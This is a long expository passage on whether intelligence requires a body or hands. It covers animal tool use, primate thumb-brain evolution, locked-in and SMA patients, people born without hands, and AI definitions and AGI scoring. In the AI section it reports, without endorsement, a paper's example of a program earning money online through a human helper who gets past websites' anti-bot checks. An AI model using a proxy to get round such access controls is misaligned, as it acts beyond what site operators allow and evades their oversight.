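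Part of this disagreement is about the word "insight". *The irreconcilability of insight*, a review of how researchers have used the word, quotes a study of crows that describes insight as allowing an animal to build mental scenarios before it acts. A study of capuchin monkeys explains insight as the spontaneous joining of actions the animal has already learned. On the second account, chaining could count as insight, so Bird and Emery and their critics might both be right about the rooks.

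Wild rooks, which are not known to use tools, probably have much the same brains as the laboratory rooks Fry and Cook. If intelligence were the *use* of tools, a rook would become intelligent when it first used a piece of wire in a laboratory. Defenders of the tool criterion can avoid this by requiring only the *ability* to use tools, which wild rooks presumably have. But they then need to explain where that ability comes from in a bird that doesn't use it. The University of Cambridge's account of the work suggests that the ability is a by-product of a general understanding of physical things. The commentary *Smart rooks use tools* adds that this understanding might have evolved through the rooks' highly social way of finding food. It also allows for the possibility that wild rooks do use tools and nobody has recognised it.

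### Tools without much thought

An antlion is an insect larva that digs a pit in loose sand and waits at the bottom. When an ant slips in and tries to climb out, the antlion flicks sand at it, which helps bring the ant back down. Because the antlion directs the sand at its prey, it is a tool user by the definition used here. Almost nobody considers it more intelligent than a rook. Teschke, Wascher and colleagues (2013) say in *Did tool-use evolve with enhanced physical cognitive abilities?* that animal tool use varies so much that researchers have had to give up the idea that tool use in itself reflects intelligence.

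Bergson could exclude the antlion because it makes nothing and doesn't vary its method. New Caledonian crows are harder to exclude because they make tools. They cut some from the barbed leaves of the pandanus plant, and these work only if the barbs face backwards from the tip. The crows usually hold them the right way round, but Teschke and colleagues report that in experiments they paid little attention to which way the barbs pointed. A crow that follows the usual steps for making the tool may finish with it the right way round without understanding barbs, much as someone can assemble a bookcase from instructions without knowing why it stands up.

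Teschke and colleagues tested whether species that use tools understand physical problems better than close relatives that don't. Birds chose between two hooked canes, one with food inside the hook, so that pulling the cane would bring the food, and one with food outside it. A bird passed if it chose correctly in at least 15 of 20 consecutive trials and met some further conditions, within a maximum of 180 trials.

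| Species | Uses tools in the wild | Solved the cane task |
|---|---|---|
| New Caledonian crow | Yes | 5 of 8 |
| Carrion and hooded crow | No | 0 of 7 |
| Woodpecker finch | Yes | 8 of 12 |

If the two groups of crows had been equally good at the task, a split this uneven would have occurred by chance about 2.6% of the time. The groups did about equally well at learning which coloured lid covered food, relearning it after the colours swapped, and opening an unfamiliar box. So the tool users seemed better at a physical problem but not at learning in general.

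Woodpecker finches, which dig insects out of crevices with twigs and cactus spines, do not fit this pattern. In an earlier study by the same group, small tree finches, which don't use tools, did as well as the woodpecker finches or better on most of the physical tasks. Teschke and colleagues suggest that the crows' tools may be complicated enough to require special abilities, while the finches' tools are not.

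Even the result for crows is weaker than it looks. Most of the New Caledonian crows had grown up in the wild, while people had raised the carrion crows by hand. The carrion crows also did worse than the small tree finches, which is strange for a bird with such a large brain. The cane is a tool, so the task may have distracted birds that had never handled one. And none of the five New Caledonian crows that solved the task passed the first variation on it.

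*Cognitive Processes Associated with Sequential Tool Use in New Caledonian Crows* raises the possibility that species differ more in motivation than in understanding. A crow that likes poking things with sticks will discover more uses for sticks than an equally intelligent crow that doesn't. If so, the number of tools a species uses partly reflects how much its members like using them.

### Tools without hands

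Some bottlenose dolphins in Shark Bay, Western Australia, tear sponges from the seabed and wear them on their snouts while they root about for fish. The sponge protects the snout from sharp stones and shells.

In 2025, Michael Weiss and colleagues reported in *Current Biology* that killer whales off the Pacific coast of North America groom one another with kelp. A whale bites off a length of stalk, and two whales then roll it between their bodies. Since the whale detaches the piece before using it, this is a simple kind of toolmaking. The whales may do it to look after their skin, to strengthen friendships, or both, and it is hard to tell which by watching them.

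The following year the same journal published a report by Antonio Osuna-Mascaró and Alice Auersperg on Veronika, a pet cow in Austria who scratches herself with a brush held in her mouth. She mostly used the bristles on her back and the smooth end of the handle on the softer skin of her underside, so she seemed to treat one object as two tools. Veronika is only one cow, and trial and error might explain her choices, because scratching with the wrong end would soon feel unpleasant. Still, few cows have a brush to pick up, so the absence of similar reports may be as poor a guide to other cows' abilities as the lack of tool use in the wild is to rooks' abilities. Bergson counted animals that use human objects among the most intelligent, so he would have had to rank her highly.

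None of these animals has hands, and neither does a rook. Using a tool requires some way of moving it, but a beak, a mouth or a pair of rolling bodies can be enough. Hands probably matter more for *making* tools, particularly Bergson's tools to make tools. To chip an axe, a person holds one stone still and strikes it with another. An animal that grips only with its mouth needs another way to hold the second stone. A dolphin might therefore never make an axe however well it understood axes, and its lack of tools would be better evidence about its body than about its intelligence.

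### Thumbs and brains

Handless tool users don't refute Anaxagoras, who was explaining why *humans* are intelligent. His causal claim needs evidence about how hands and brains evolved.

*Human dexterity and brains evolved hand in hand* (Baker, Barton and Venditti, 2025) compared the thumbs and brains of 95 living and extinct primate species, including six hominins (humans and extinct species more closely related to us than to chimpanzees). The study looked at thumbs because a thumb that is long compared with the fingers makes it easier to pinch and turn small objects.

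A gorilla has a longer thumb and a bigger brain than a marmoset simply because it is a bigger animal. Baker and colleagues therefore asked whether large-brained species have longer thumbs than their finger length would predict. In outline, they fitted the equation

log(thumb) = a + b × log(finger) + c × log(brain)

where the first two measurements are the lengths of bones in the palm at the base of the thumb and index finger. If c is above zero, larger brains go with longer thumbs for the same finger length. Their estimates of c were between 0.11 and 0.13. Taking 0.12, a species with twice the brain size would have a thumb bone 2^0.12, or about 1.09, times as long, which is an increase of 9%.

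Baker and colleagues also used evolutionary trees to correct for shared ancestry. Two species of macaque may both have long thumbs because they inherited them from the same ancestor, so they can't be treated as independent evidence. Because nobody knows exactly which tree is right, the researchers repeated the analysis on 100 trees and found the link every time.

The link between thumb length and brain size doesn't depend on humans, because it remained in an analysis that left out all hominins. Human thumbs are exceptionally long relative to our fingers, but not for a primate with our brain size. The only hominin that stood out after accounting for brain size was *Australopithecus sediba*, whose thumb was longer than expected.

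People have seen 28 of the living species use tools, but those species didn't have longer thumbs than the others, whether or not the researchers controlled for brain size. This counts against the idea that primates evolved dexterous hands and large brains specifically for tools. Handling food may have mattered more.

Baker and colleagues also studied brain size, and they say explicitly that they don't treat it as a measure of general cognitive ability. Part of the extra brain size could come from the need to control nimble fingers. In a smaller sample of 49 species, thumb length was linked with the size of the neocortex, the brain's large outer layer, which helps control the hands, among many other things. To their surprise, they found no link with the cerebellum, which also helps control fine movement. The pattern may not hold beyond primates, as they cite a 1999 study by Iwaniuk, Pellis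 and Whishaw that found no correlation between brain size and forelimb dexterity in land carnivores.

We can't tell from a correlation across species whether dexterous hands or larger brains came first. The equation predicts thumbs from brains, but we could rearrange it to predict brains from thumbs. Dexterous hands might have made larger brains worth having, as Anaxagoras would expect, or the reverse, which is closer to Aristotle. Each could also have encouraged the other in small steps, which is how Baker and colleagues interpret their results. Or something else could have favoured both, such as a diet of hard-to-extract food.

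Knowing when hands and brains changed would help more than correlations between them. *The evolution of human and ape hand proportions* concludes that the human thumb, which is long relative to the fingers, has needed little change since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees. Human brains have roughly tripled in size since then. These findings may still be consistent with a link between thumb length and brain size. If thumb bone length scales as brain size to the power 0.12, tripling the brain goes with a thumb bone only 14% longer, which could count as little change over several million years.

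In our lineage, a hand with nearly modern proportions probably came before most of the growth in the brain. This favours Anaxagoras over Aristotle on the order of events, but the hand may still not have caused the brain to grow. The same study found that capuchin monkeys and gelada baboons independently evolved thumbs that are long relative to their fingers. Geladas use theirs mainly for picking grass, and their brains have not tripled in size as ours did.

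## People who cannot move or have no hands

A person may not need hands, or any movement, to be intelligent, even if dexterous hands helped our ancestors evolve large brains. Adults who have lost almost all movement can help to show whether intelligence survives without action. But these adults could move earlier in life, and intelligence might need action only while it develops, so their cases can't show whether a child could become intelligent without acting.

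### Answering with the eyes

Locked-in syndrome usually follows a stroke in the brainstem that stops the brain's commands from reaching the muscles. In the classical form, patients are conscious but can only blink and move their eyes up and down. *Consciousness in the Locked-in Syndrome* (Gosseries, Bruno and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes this from an incomplete form, in which patients have some other movement, and a total form, in which they can't move even their eyes.

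Doctors can easily mistake these patients for unconscious ones. Gosseries and colleagues describe a survey of 44 patients whose diagnosis took 78 days on average. In 55% of cases, a relative was the first to notice that the patient was conscious, and in 23% it was a doctor. In the New York institution where Julia Tavalaro lived, people knew her as "the vegetable" for six years, until her family noticed her trying to smile at a dirty joke. She later wrote poetry. Her family had new evidence of her intelligence, but there is no reason to think she had just become more intelligent.

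Jean-Dominique Bauby, the editor of the French magazine *Elle*, wrote a book after a stroke left him able to move only his left eyelid. He composed each passage in his head. A helper then recited the alphabet, starting with the most common letters, until he blinked at the one he wanted. In the English version of this order, E, T, A and O come first and Z comes last, so spelling "eat" takes 6 recited letters and "zoo" takes 34. Because dictation was so slow, he had good reason to plan his sentences before he started blinking.

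Patients who write books are unusual, so tests on a wider group are better evidence. In her doctoral thesis, *Altération et récupération de la conscience chez les patients cérébro-lésés*, Schnakers (2008) describes testing ten patients with her colleagues, one to seven years after the patients' injuries. Eight answered with their eyes or eyelids, and two with small head movements they had regained. For example, one looked up for yes and down for no, and another blinked once or twice. They answered every question twice, as a check. Forty healthy people took the tests she had redesigned, also answering only with their eyes.

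Psychologists usually test short-term memory by asking people to repeat a string of digits. These patients instead heard two strings and signalled whether the second matched the first or, in a harder version, reversed it. In a card-sorting test, they had to work out from feedback whether the examiner was matching cards by colour, shape or number. After ten correct answers in a row, the examiner changed the rule without warning, so the patient had to notice that the old rule no longer worked and find the new one.

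Four of the ten patients scored in the normal range on every test, and all ten did so on the vocabulary test. Three patients' scores show how much the rest varied. The figures in brackets are averages for healthy people of similar age and education.

| | Patient 9 | Patient 4 | Patient 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage above the brainstem | None listed | Thalamus | Thalamus and cortex |
| Years since injury | 7 | 7 | 1.5 |
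| Longest string recognised in reverse | 8 (5.1) | 2 (6.9) | 2 (5.1) |
| Card-sorting errors | 9% (16%) | 21% (16%) | 42% (16%) |
| Words matched to pictures, out of 80 | 79 (79.3) | 76 (79.3) | 63 (79.3) |
| Vocabulary percentile | 97th | 50th | 19th |

Schnakers attributes the clearest deficits to damage beyond the brainstem. The thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, contributes to memory and attention. Patient 10 also had damage to parts of the cortex involved in language and switching strategies.

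Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The patients learned most of their vocabulary before they became ill, so the card-sorting test is better evidence of how well they can think now. The memory test is rough, because someone guessing yes or no would pass a string of any given length about 36% of the time. Schnakers is also rather generous to a man who got 41% of his cards wrong. She doubts he had a serious problem, because he made fewer errors later in the test.

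It is also uncertain whether the site of the damage explains the deficits. Nine other patients took 19 short tests that required only yes-or-no answers. As a group, they had trouble with complex sentences, mental arithmetic and problem solving, but their difficulties were not associated with damage at any particular site.

Still, it is hard to blame the deficits on immobility. If losing movement gradually reduced intelligence, patients should get worse the longer they stayed paralysed, but patient 9 did well after seven years. Another patient scored 35 on an attention test two months after her stroke, below the typical 39, but scored 40 four months later, while she was still locked in.

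We can't use these patients to estimate how often intelligence survives paralysis. One standard definition of the syndrome requires preserved basic cognitive abilities, so doctors may give a different diagnosis to patients who have lost them. But a few clear cases are enough to refute the claim that adults must keep handling objects to remain intelligent.

### When even the eyes stop

People who can't move their eyes either are much harder to study. Many of them have amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that gradually destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. *The use of P300-based BCIs in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* points out that all standard tests of thinking need some motor response, and even tests based on blinking are useless for these patients.

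A brain-computer interface, which turns brain signals into choices on a screen, can sometimes replace the missing movement. In *Conditional associative learning examined in a paralyzed patient with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, researchers used one to test a man with no reliable control of his muscles. He learned to pair symbols and then grouped symbols that were linked only indirectly, as healthy people do. This is a form of inference, but he was only one patient, and the interface gave him a way to respond.

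Kübler and Birbaumer (2008), in *Brain–computer interfaces and communication in paralysis*, found that patients who were already completely locked in had not learned to communicate through a brain–computer interface. They suggested that people may stop thinking towards goals when their wishes never have an effect. This would be an important exception to the finding that people remain intelligent after they lose the ability to act.

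But brain disease could also explain these failures. According to *Screening for Cognitive Function in Complete Immobility Using Brain–Machine Interfaces*, about half of people with ALS have cognitive deficits, mostly mild, and 5% to 15% develop dementia. *Disorder of consciousness rather than complete Locked-In Syndrome* favours the diagnosis in its title for two men who lost even their eye signals. These men are the closest real cases to the imagined beings with no outputs, and nobody can yet tell whether such patients lose their thoughts because they can't act.

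### Kittens on a carousel

Richard Held and Alan Hein ran the best-known experiment on whether animals need to move to develop normally. In *Movement-Produced Stimulation in the Development of Visually Guided Behavior* (1963), they raised ten pairs of kittens, most of them in darkness until they were strong enough for the apparatus. Each pair spent three hours a day in a lit drum with striped walls. One kitten, harnessed to one end of a bar, walked in circles around a central post. Its partner sat in a small gondola at the other end, which carried it around whenever the first kitten walked. The two kittens saw much the same things, but only the active one saw the stripes move because of its own steps.

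Held and Hein then lowered each kitten towards a surface. Only the active kittens stretched out their paws in time to meet it. They also put the kittens on a narrow bridge with a shallow drop on one side and what looked like a deep drop on the other. The active kittens always stepped down on the shallow side, while the passive kittens chose either side about equally often. The passive kittens also didn't blink when an object came towards them.

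This experiment tested only the use of sight to guide movement, though people sometimes cite it as proof that minds need action. The passive kittens could walk and follow a moving object with their eyes. Held and Hein didn't give them problems to solve. After two days of moving freely in a lit room, passive kittens could reach for the surface and avoid the deep side, so they had missed some practice but could still learn.

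The passive kittens could move their legs in the gondola and walk about in the dark, but they had no chance to see the results of their own walking. A child who can't walk but can turn her head and eyes is in a better position, because what she sees changes when she moves them.

### Children who have never walked

Spinal muscular atrophy (SMA) is a genetic disease that kills the nerve cells in the spinal cord that control muscles. Without treatment, children with type 1, which begins before six months, never sit up by themselves. Those with type 2 can sit but not walk, and those with type 3 can walk, often with difficulty. Unlike locked-in adults, many of these children have moved about very little in their lives, so they can help show whether intelligence develops without that experience.

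In *Intelligence and cognitive function in children and adolescents with spinal muscular atrophy* (2002), von Gontard and colleagues tested 96 children and adolescents aged 6 to 18 with all three types of spinal muscular atrophy (SMA), and compared them with 45 healthy siblings and 59 other healthy children. *Cognitive and neurodevelopmental outcomes in spinal muscular atrophy* (Gnazzo, Pisanò and colleagues, 2026), a review of 23 studies, gives the average scores. The children with SMA averaged 109.6 on a test of visual patterns, where 100 is the norm, and 103.8 on a broader test of reasoning. Their average verbal IQ was 113.8, and the adolescents with SMA had higher verbal IQs than the healthy adolescents.

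Von Gontard and colleagues suggested that these children make up for their physical limits by acquiring knowledge and mental skills. This is plausible, since a child who can't play football may spend more time reading and talking. Families who agree to a long series of tests may also be unusually interested in education, though comparing the children with their brothers and sisters partly controls for this.

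Finding hidden objects is a better test of the view that children learn about space by moving through it. In *Spatial cognition in young children with spinal muscular atrophy* (2002), Jean Rivière and Roger Lécuyer gave search tasks to 12 children with type 2 spinal muscular atrophy, aged 18 months to 3 years. They did no worse than 12 healthy children, according to a later review, *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1*. The groups were small enough that a modest difference could have gone unnoticed, but the children didn't need to walk to learn where to look.

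Rivière and Lécuyer later found a task on which children with SMA did better than healthy ones. An experimenter held a toy in her hand, moved her hand under three cloths in turn, and left the toy under the second. Healthy toddlers often looked under the third, the last place the hand had been. They made fewer mistakes when Rivière and Lécuyer put weights on their arms. It seems that being able to reach quickly can get in the way of thinking.

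### Why type 1 is harder to interpret

Results conflict for type 1, the most severe of the three forms. Gnazzo and colleagues describe 22 untreated children with a median IQ of 120, none of whom scored below 100. Of 20 other children, who had received modern drugs or gene therapy, 11 scored below 85, compared with about 3 in 20 people in the general population.

The untreated children were unusual survivors, so comparing them with the treated children doesn't show that treatment lowers intelligence. Without treatment, children with type 1 usually die before they are two, but the untreated group had a median age of five, and more than half had the mildest form of type 1. Treatment now keeps sicker children alive, and treated children who needed help with breathing or feeding were more likely to have low scores.

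Tests that need movement can also make children look less intelligent than they are. In a group of 57 children with spinal muscular atrophy types 2 and 3, 83% had normal or above-average IQs, but those with weaker muscles tended to do worse on tests of processing speed, some of which require quick pencil work. The need to move can't fully explain low scores, though, because when Polido and colleagues let 12 children with type 1 match pairs of pictures by looking at them, the children still made more mistakes and took longer than healthy children. Polido and colleagues thought that the children had had too little contact with their surroundings. The disease may also affect the brain directly, because the protein these children lack is active throughout the body, and mice with too little of it have abnormalities in brain areas involved in memory.

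*Beyond Gross Motor Function* (Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that hands might matter. The researchers tested 32 treated children with type 1, aged 18 to 30 months. All of them scored at the bottom of the scale for large movements such as walking, yet 18 scored in the average range or above on the cognitive scale. This is strong evidence that a toddler can think about as well as others her age without having walked.

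The children's hand skill varied much more. On a scale where 10 is typical, the 18 children with higher cognitive scores had a median of 9 for hand skill, and the other 14 had a median of 3. Across all 32, the rank correlation between hand skill and cognitive score was 0.65, where 1 would mean that both put the children in the same order. The correlation stayed about as strong after Biagi and colleagues adjusted for differences in large movements, which had no significant link with cognitive scores.

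Biagi and colleagues think that children may form their early ideas about objects by grasping and exploring them. They accept that there are other explanations. Some of the cognitive tasks involve reaching, so clumsy children could score lower because of their hand skills, although the examiners gave credit whenever a child achieved the goal, however awkwardly. Hand skill correlated even more strongly with language (0.75). That makes it less likely that the need to reach explains everything, but we would also expect it if the disease harmed several parts of the brain at once. A bright child might also practise more with her hands because she is more curious.

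An experiment that gave some children more chances to act would help separate these explanations. After early training with powered wheelchairs, 32 toddlers with type 1 had better social and cognitive functioning at 8 to 16 weeks. But toddlers learn a lot in four months anyway, so this is only weak evidence that steering a wheelchair helped them think.

### People born without hands

Some people are born with no arms or very short ones, but with no disease that affects the brain. Studying them can help test *motor simulation*, the theory that we understand other people's movements by rehearsing them in our own motor system without moving. If the theory is right, someone who has never had hands should find it hard to understand what other people do with theirs.

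*Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza, 2016) reports eight experiments with a small group of people without hands. Despite some variation between individuals, they recognised, remembered and predicted hand and arm movements as efficiently as people with hands.

Many people born without hands use their feet skilfully to write, eat or hold tools, so a defender of motor simulation could say that they rehearse hand movements with their feet. *Aplasics Born without Hands Mirror the Goal of Hand Actions with Their Feet* (Gazzola et al., 2007) provides some evidence for this. In scans of two people born without hands, watching a hand grasp something activated brain areas they used to control their own feet.

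People tend to see a moving arm as slightly further along than it really is, except when the next position would be awkward for an arm. Vannuscorps and Caramazza found that participants without arms made the same error, with the same exception. They couldn't easily have learned what arms can do from using their feet, because a leg bends differently from an arm, so they probably learned it by watching other people's arms.

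In most people, part of the visual system responds strongly to pictures of both hands and tools. *Sensorimotor-independent development of hands and tools selectivity in the visual cortex* (Striem-Amit, Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2017) reports brain scans of five people born without hands, all of whom used tools with their feet. Four of them showed the usual overlap, which suggests that it doesn't depend on years of holding tools by hand.

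The participants didn't need hands for this part of the brain to develop. Striem-Amit and her colleagues concluded that inherited connections largely determine how it develops, but it may instead have developed because the participants had spent their lives watching other people hold tools.

These studies show that people can understand hands without having them, but the participants had all used tools, so the studies don't show that people could understand tools without ever using one. The studies also didn't measure general intelligence, so they are evidence against a particular theory of how we understand actions rather than against every claim that action helps thought develop.

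### What is left of the causal claim

People who think intelligence arises through action have a good reply, which is that everyone in these studies could act. The locked-in patients moved their eyes, and the people born without hands used their feet. The children with SMA could choose where to look, and many could also speak or use their hands a little. They all also lived among people who could act for them. A child who can't build a tower of bricks can tell her father where to put the next one and see whether the tower falls, so she learns whether her choice was good even though he does the lifting.

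This reply also fits the kitten results. The passive kittens lacked a connection between what they did and what they saw, but a child who directs her father has that connection. Children may need to be able to affect at least something, and notice the result, to become intelligent. These studies don't count against this, because none included a child who had grown up without any way to affect the world, and nobody could ethically raise one that way.

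The reply weakens the causal claim, though. If eye movements or a few words are enough, the claim is no longer about hands or tools in particular. It requires only action in the weakest sense, which is having some output whose effects the agent can sense.

Stronger versions of the claim fit the evidence less well. Adults don't need to keep handling objects to stay intelligent, children don't need to walk to develop normal intelligence, and people don't need hands to understand what hands do. Handling objects, by hand or foot, may still make learning faster or easier, and the results from type 1 are a good reason to investigate this further.

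Anaxagoras's claim could still be true of humanity as a whole. The children von Gontard tested learned words, numbers and stories from people who had hands, and from ancestors who had used theirs to make things. A child without hands can grow up intelligent in such a community, but a species without hands might not have built one.

These cases are a more serious problem for the constitutive claim. Its defenders can say that a locked-in carpenter still has her skill and has lost only the means to use it, but they can't say this of a child who has never had the strength to handle much and yet reasons as well as her classmates. They could count her speech and gaze as skilled physical engagement, but then they would also have to count someone who solves an equation and blinks out the answer, even though the intelligence was needed to solve the equation and not to blink.

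## Computer programs without bodies

A chess program has no body in the sense used here, unlike a locked-in patient, who can hardly move but can blink out the answer to an equation. If programs like this can be intelligent, intelligence doesn't require a body.

Alan Turing considered thinking machines with and without bodies in his 1948 paper *Intelligent Machinery*. Brooks describes the robot Turing had in mind, which would have television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels, and motors for handling things. Its computer would be so big that it would have to control the robot from a distance. Turing thought building such a robot was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but also slow and impractical. He preferred to find out what a "brain" could do more or less without a body, and listed five fields for it: games such as chess and poker, learning languages, translation,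 cryptography and mathematics.

A machine can work in all five fields just by receiving and sending symbols. But Turing was choosing a practical line of research, not defining intelligence, so someone who thinks a body would help a machine learn could agree with his choice.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing proposed what is now called the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He liked this format because it separates physical abilities from intellectual ones. He didn't want to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. People who see intelligence as the ability to act in the world could object that the test leaves out manual skill before anyone has shown that it isn't part of intelligence.

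Turing also suggested writing a program like a child's mind and then teaching it. The program would have no legs and might have no eyes. He wasn't worried about this, because Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two, had shown that teaching works as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions.

Keller is a weaker example than Turing needed, because she could use her hands, and her teacher, Anne Sullivan, taught her by spelling words into her palm. Her case shows that someone can become educated without sight or hearing, but leaves open whether they could without touch or movement. The children with spinal muscular atrophy are better evidence about movement, although they too can feel and see. Two-way communication is still a very modest requirement, since it involves action only in the weakest sense of producing some output.

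Turing thought that the orders a machine without limbs could obey would be rather intellectual, such as an order about which rule of logic to apply next. A proof allows many steps at each stage, and he thought that choosing well among them makes a reasoner brilliant, though one who chooses badly can still avoid mistakes. These choices don't require limbs, and his account of them is close to a goal-centred view of intelligence.

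### Grounding without a body

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a program that only manipulates symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every word leads only to more words. The program lacks *grounding*, a consistent link between its symbols and something outside them. Ma and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* that an intelligent agent needs this link but doesn't need a body to get it.

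Ma and Narayanan count an agent as intelligent if it has motivation, can make predictions, understands causes and learns from experience. Motivation involves preferring some states to others. Symbols alone give a program no reason to prefer one state to another, so Ma and Narayanan think the preference has to come from outside, for instance from people who rate its answers. They don't think the agent has to be alive. Surviving in a changing world is a hard goal, but they say a hard enough goal in a rich enough digital world could also require intelligence.

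They think prediction is the only one of the four that an agent can have without grounding, because language models predict text extremely well from its statistics. To understand causes, an agent also has to change something and see what follows. A program can do this wherever the rules stay the same, for example by editing a line of code and running the code again to see whether the error is gone. To learn from experience, an agent must tell better results from worse ones and find ways to get the better ones. Programs already do this in chess and Go, where they have reached superhuman strength by playing against themselves.

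If these four properties are enough for intelligence, and a program can have all of them without a body, then intelligence doesn't require a body. That argument is valid, but the argument that intelligence requires grounding is weaker. Ma and Narayanan compare their four properties with five published definitions, including Legg and Hutter's and Chollet's, and conclude that anything with all four is intelligent. This would show that the properties are sufficient for intelligence, but not that they are necessary. Even if the four properties require grounding, an agent might be intelligent without having all four, and so might not need grounding. Ma and Narayanan add that prediction alone doesn't satisfy any of the five definitions, but some other combination of abilities might. Chalmers's pure thinkers, for instance, could prove theorems without any surroundings to ground their symbols in.

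The conclusion about bodies also depends heavily on Ma and Narayanan's definition of embodiment as spatial presence in the physical world. A computer in a data centre has that, but they reply that the agent is the computation, which would be the same on different hardware. By that reasoning, the program that runs a robot has no body either, since an engineer could move it to another chip. They also say that embodiment is sufficient for intelligence, which can't be right under their definition, because a pebble is present in space but isn't intelligent.

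Still, they require an agent to sense and act in a continuous loop and to learn from the results, which is much of what Brooks wanted a body for. People who think that intelligence requires sensing and acting, whether in a room or on a computer network, could accept nearly all of their argument, but people who think it requires arms and legs will object that the argument settles the question by definition.

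Ma and Narayanan also answer the objection that digital worlds contain too little detail. They say this limit is practical rather than fundamental, because a computer can reconstruct a continuous signal from separate samples taken at more than twice the signal's highest frequency. Human hearing stops at about 20,000 vibrations a second, so the 44,100 samples a second on a CD can capture everything a listener hears.

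It is hard to record how an egg feels in the hand. Ma and Narayanan concede that a body may be the only practical way to acquire physical intuition, and that artificial intelligence will probably come first from machines with bodies. But they think an agent that exists only online doesn't need physical intuition, because intelligence is mastery of one's own environment. This is hard to reconcile with Legg and Hutter's definition, which requires success in a wide range of environments. If mastering one's own environment were enough, Deep Blue would be highly intelligent even though it could only play chess.

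Their example of an intelligent program is one that earns money online by selling computer code and data processing. A cooperative human transfers the money and gets past the checks that websites use to block bots. This human only follows instructions and could be replaced by another obedient helper, so the program is doing the thinking. The program still needs someone with legal standing and a bank account, but these are means of acting rather than intelligence.

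### What a body might contribute

Subhomoy Bakshi, who works at a law firm in New Delhi, gives bodies a bigger role. In *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), he lists embodiment among 23 things he thinks general intelligence depends on. He draws partly on George Lakoff and Mark Johnson, who argue that people build abstract ideas out of bodily experience. For instance, we speak of "grasping" an argument and say that prices "rise", although nothing moves upward.

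Bakshi also cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio, whose patients could still reason logically but made poor decisions after losing access to the bodily signals that normally influence choices. He adds that our ancestors had limited food and were easily injured, and that this shaped how people pay attention, remember and take risks.

Bakshi isn't satisfied by putting a language model in charge of a robot, which he calls an inversion of human development. A child handles cups before she learns the word "cup", but the models that now control robots get most of their understanding of words like "cup" and "gently" from text and pictures on the internet, and are only then trained with a real arm. He is right about the order, but it matters only if the robot ends up with worse concepts, and the order alone doesn't show that.

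The rest of his evidence is about people. The evidence from Damasio's patients suggests that human decisions use bodily signals, but not that every possible decision-maker must use them. The people born without hands understood hand movements as efficiently as anyone else, which suggests that a person can learn a good deal about an action by watching it.

Bakshi himself says that the strong claim, that a system without a body can't achieve general intelligence, "goes beyond the available evidence". He defends a milder one, that bodily experience gives people ways of thinking that training on language alone can't provide. He also accepts that a system could ground its symbols without a biological body, so his view is closer to Ma and Narayanan's than it first appears. But his milder claim makes it harder to justify including embodiment on his list, which he says contains only what every general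 intelligence would need. He admits that his case for this need is weaker for embodiment than for grounding.

Bakshi predicts that no single advance will bring proportional gains in both physical tasks and abstract reasoning within one generation of models. He would abandon this prediction if one model, without retraining for particular tasks, improved on both by amounts within a factor of two of each other.

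The result could depend on how researchers measure a gain. Suppose a new model raises its maths score from 90% to 95% and its score on household tasks from 20% to 40%. Its gain on household tasks is 20 points, four times its gain in maths, so the prediction holds. But if researchers count the share of failures removed, the model has improved twice as much in maths, where it removed half of its failures rather than a quarter, and the prediction fails. Even a clear result in Bakshi's favour wouldn't show that intelligence needs a body, because a lack of training data alone could make robots improve more slowly.

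Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, take a middle position, though not a completely consistent one. They say that our general idea of intelligence should leave room for agents with different bodies or none at all, but later they list embodiment as one of four elements of intelligence, along with invention, inference and self-awareness. One way to reconcile these claims is to read the list as an account of humanity's greatest achievements, such as symphonies and scientific theories, which is how they introduce it.

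The main reasons given for requiring a body are that it gives an agent needs, and so a reason to be curious, and that it lets the agent check its ideas against the world. A locked-in patient can't move but still gets hungry and feels pain, and so meets this requirement. The requirement therefore doesn't support the view that intelligence is skill in handling things.

Pothos and Widdows give that view more support when they discuss prejudice against manual work. They observe that when a boiler breaks down, people have tended to consider the person who writes up the fault and orders the parts more intelligent than the person who mends it. They think we should judge by how complex the task is, whether it involves words, mathematics or hands. That seems fair to the person mending the boiler, but it gives us no reason to rank a simple physical task above a hard calculation.

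### Leaving physical skill out of the score

Researchers who define artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with something like the breadth of human ability, must decide whether it includes physical skill. In 2023, Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed ranking AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can do. They thought physical abilities would make a system more general but shouldn't be required for AGI. They rated the best language models of the time "Emerging", the lowest level of AGI.

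*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, leaves out physical skill. It counts a system as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an educated adult. The test covers ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total, taken from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities. One version of that theory lists sixteen broad abilities, including touch, awareness of one's own movements and physical coordination. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude six physical or sensory ones, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes, so a program could score 100% without being able to move anything.

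*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives physical skill half the weight in its measure of how general a system is:

G = 0.5 × (average cognitive score) + 0.5 × (sensorimotor score)

Four kinds of reasoning (quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal) each count for one eighth of the average, and sensing and moving together count for the other half. A program with perfect reasoning and no body would score 0.5, less than a robot that scored 0.6 on everything.

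A locked-in patient with excellent reasoning would also get only about half marks. That may be reasonable for G's stated purpose, which is to measure how many human functions a system can reproduce, but it would make G a bad measure of intelligence. Hendrycks's score avoids this problem, though it doesn't measure whether his program would be useful in a kitchen. Both groups started from the same classification of human abilities, so the classification doesn't determine which weights are right.

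### Planning problems in disguise

A program without a body can still be tested on planning, and for some years the results were poor. A 2022 workshop paper cited in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) was titled *Large language models still can't plan*. The same line of research produced PlanBench, a set of planning problems for language models.

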